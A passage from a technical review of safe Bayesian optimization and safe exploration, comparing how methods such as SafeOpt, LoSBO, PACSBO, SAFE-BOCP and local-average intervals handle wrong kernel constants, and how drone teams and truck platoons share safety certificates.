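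Simulating the whole function also removes the need for the norm, but gives up worst-case guarantees. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* notes that earlier estimates of B and L are either heuristic or have guarantees that average over possible functions. Such an average can hide frequent failures on a particular function, as the table of SafeOpt runs showed.

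### Limiting the rate of violations

If no assumption about the constraint function is credible, a method can still limit how often trials are unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) does this with an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP. The algorithm uses online conformal prediction to adjust the width of its intervals according to past errors, so it becomes more cautious after a violation and less cautious after safe trials.

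A simplified version shows why this needs no kernel, B or L. A caution level starts at 0, rises by 1 − a after each violation and falls by a after each safe trial, where a is a small number. While the level is at least 1, the algorithm tries only seeds, which are safe, so the level can never exceed 2. After T trials with V violations, the level is V − aT, so V is at most aT + 2. With a = 0.06, there are at most five violations in 50 trials, whatever the constraint function.

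The user picks a rate α above zero, and at most a share α of the trials is unsafe. This holds with certainty if the algorithm can observe exactly whether each trial was safe, and with probability at least 1 − δ if the observations are noisy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests drug candidates and wants to limit how many have side effects. For the platoon, α = 0.1 would permit up to five collisions in 50 runs.

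### Cheaper intervals, still with a known slope

The last reply mainly concerns computing time. Adding a reading to a GP becomes slow when there are many readings, because the cost grows with the cube of their number. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the GP with a local average. In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell on a map is the mean of all readings within a distance λ. After n such readings, the true value lies within

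Lλ + (σ/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + n)/δ))

of the estimate, where σ limits the noise and |S| is the number of cells. The first term covers the difference between the cell and its neighbours, and it never shrinks. With L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, 400 cells and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100. Each new reading changes the estimates only for nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however long the search has run.

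With probability at least 1 − δ, an agent that uses these intervals never enters an unsafe cell. The proof doesn't need a norm bound, but it does need L to be correct. Murali and colleagues tested the method on a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, where a slope above 29 degrees counts as unsafe. They kept L = 0.08 from an earlier test on random maps. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, this value allows a 29-degree slope next to a 25.4-degree one but not a flatter one, and the slope of cratered ground may well change more sharply than that.

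The paper's agent explored in 0.8 seconds and made no unsafe moves. A GP-based method with a hand-set confidence parameter took 10.7 seconds and made one unsafe move, but a difference of one move is too small to rank the two on safety. The paper also reports 1,979 certified cells against 674, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells.

The proposed remedies for wrong constants require different information from the user and give different guarantees when that information is correct. All of them also need a safe seed, meaning an initial set of points known to be safe.

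| Method | What the user supplies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | kernel, B, L, noise limit | no unsafe trial, with probability 1 − δ |
| LoSBO | L, hard noise limit E | no unsafe trial, with certainty |
| PACSBO | kernel, random functions with a high enough average norm | B is large enough with probability 1 − δ |
| Successor to PACSBO | kernel, noise limit, random functions with norms distributed like the true one | no unsafe trial, with probability (1 − γ)(1 − δ) and confidence 1 − κ |
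| Simulated noise | kernel, exact norm, noise simulator | each round's noise stays within its limit with probability 1 − ν and confidence 1 − κ |
| Simulated functions | simulators for the function and the noise | each round's intervals hold with probability 1 − ν and confidence 1 − κ |
| SAFE-BOCP | violation rate α above 0 | at most a share α of unsafe trials |
| Local averages | L, noise limit | no unsafe trial, with probability 1 − δ |

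### When a whole team relies on the same constant

SafeMaC's drones share one hazard model, so if its length-scale is too long, all their safety certificates are wrong in the same places. Three drones can then enter three unsafe cells in the same round, before any of them has sent back a warning. Assuming the wrong correlation between agents has the same effect when they use each other's data.

Pooling readings helps the team detect a wrong constant. After each round, the team can calculate the smallest norm of any function that fits all the readings, allowing for noise, and stop if that norm exceeds the assumed bound B.

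A constant that is right for one agent can also be too low for the team. If the team's score is a sum of one function per truck and the kernel is the matching sum, the squared norms add up, by the formula Wang and colleagues give for additive kernels. Eight functions with norm 2 each then have a total norm of up to 5.7. An engineer who estimates B = 2 on a single truck and uses it for the platoon could therefore set the bound too low by a factor of almost three.

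In the distributed platoon, Tokmak and colleagues assume one B and one hand-designed kernel for all trucks and all rounds. But the trucks' functions are not equally difficult, because a truck at the end of the row observes fewer gains than one in the middle. B has to be large enough for the truck whose score changes most abruptly due to factors it cannot observe, which makes all the others more cautious than necessary. Separate values would avoid this but would require justifying eight constants instead of one.

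Separate models also require the team to divide δ, which widens the confidence intervals only slightly. The proof by Murali and colleagues already divides δ among all cells and two functions, and dividing it further among eight agents raises the half-width after ten readings from 0.142 to 0.148. Estimating B separately has a larger effect. If eight trucks each use the successor to PACSBO and divide γ and κ by eight, each truck has to set B to about the third-largest of its 1,000 simulated norms instead of the 80th-largest. Dividing the failure probabilities protects the team only against unlucky noise or simulations, and no choice of δ makes the certificates valid if L is too low.

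LoSBO's rule suggests a simpler certificate for a team, which follows from the rule for dividing the margin but is not a published theorem. After the trucks drive with a joint action and all receive the reading y, each truck i may move by up to r_i, provided the radii sum to at most (y − E − h)/L. With y = 1, E = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 0.7, two trucks can each move by 0.64. The trucks don't need a GP, B or knowledge of each other's gains, so the whole team's safety depends on L and E. They cannot disagree about the limit because they all use the same reading.

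Trucks that keep their own GPs can disagree about which gains are safe. Suppose truck 2 is the expert and certifies a list of gains, but truck 3's model gives a lower bound below the threshold for the gains it and its neighbours are about to use. Under the expert rule, truck 3 has to comply. This is safe if truck 2's interval is valid, but if truck 2 has underestimated B, truck 3's lower bound may be the only warning that the gains could be unsafe.

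The team could instead give every truck a veto. Before each run, each truck sends its neighbours the gain it will use, and the run goes ahead only if every truck's lower bound is at least h. All the bounds refer to the same score, so the run is safe if even one interval is valid. The team would cancel more runs and explore more slowly. The veto also adds little protection if all the trucks use the same wrong kernel and the same B, because their intervals are then likely to be wrong at the same time.
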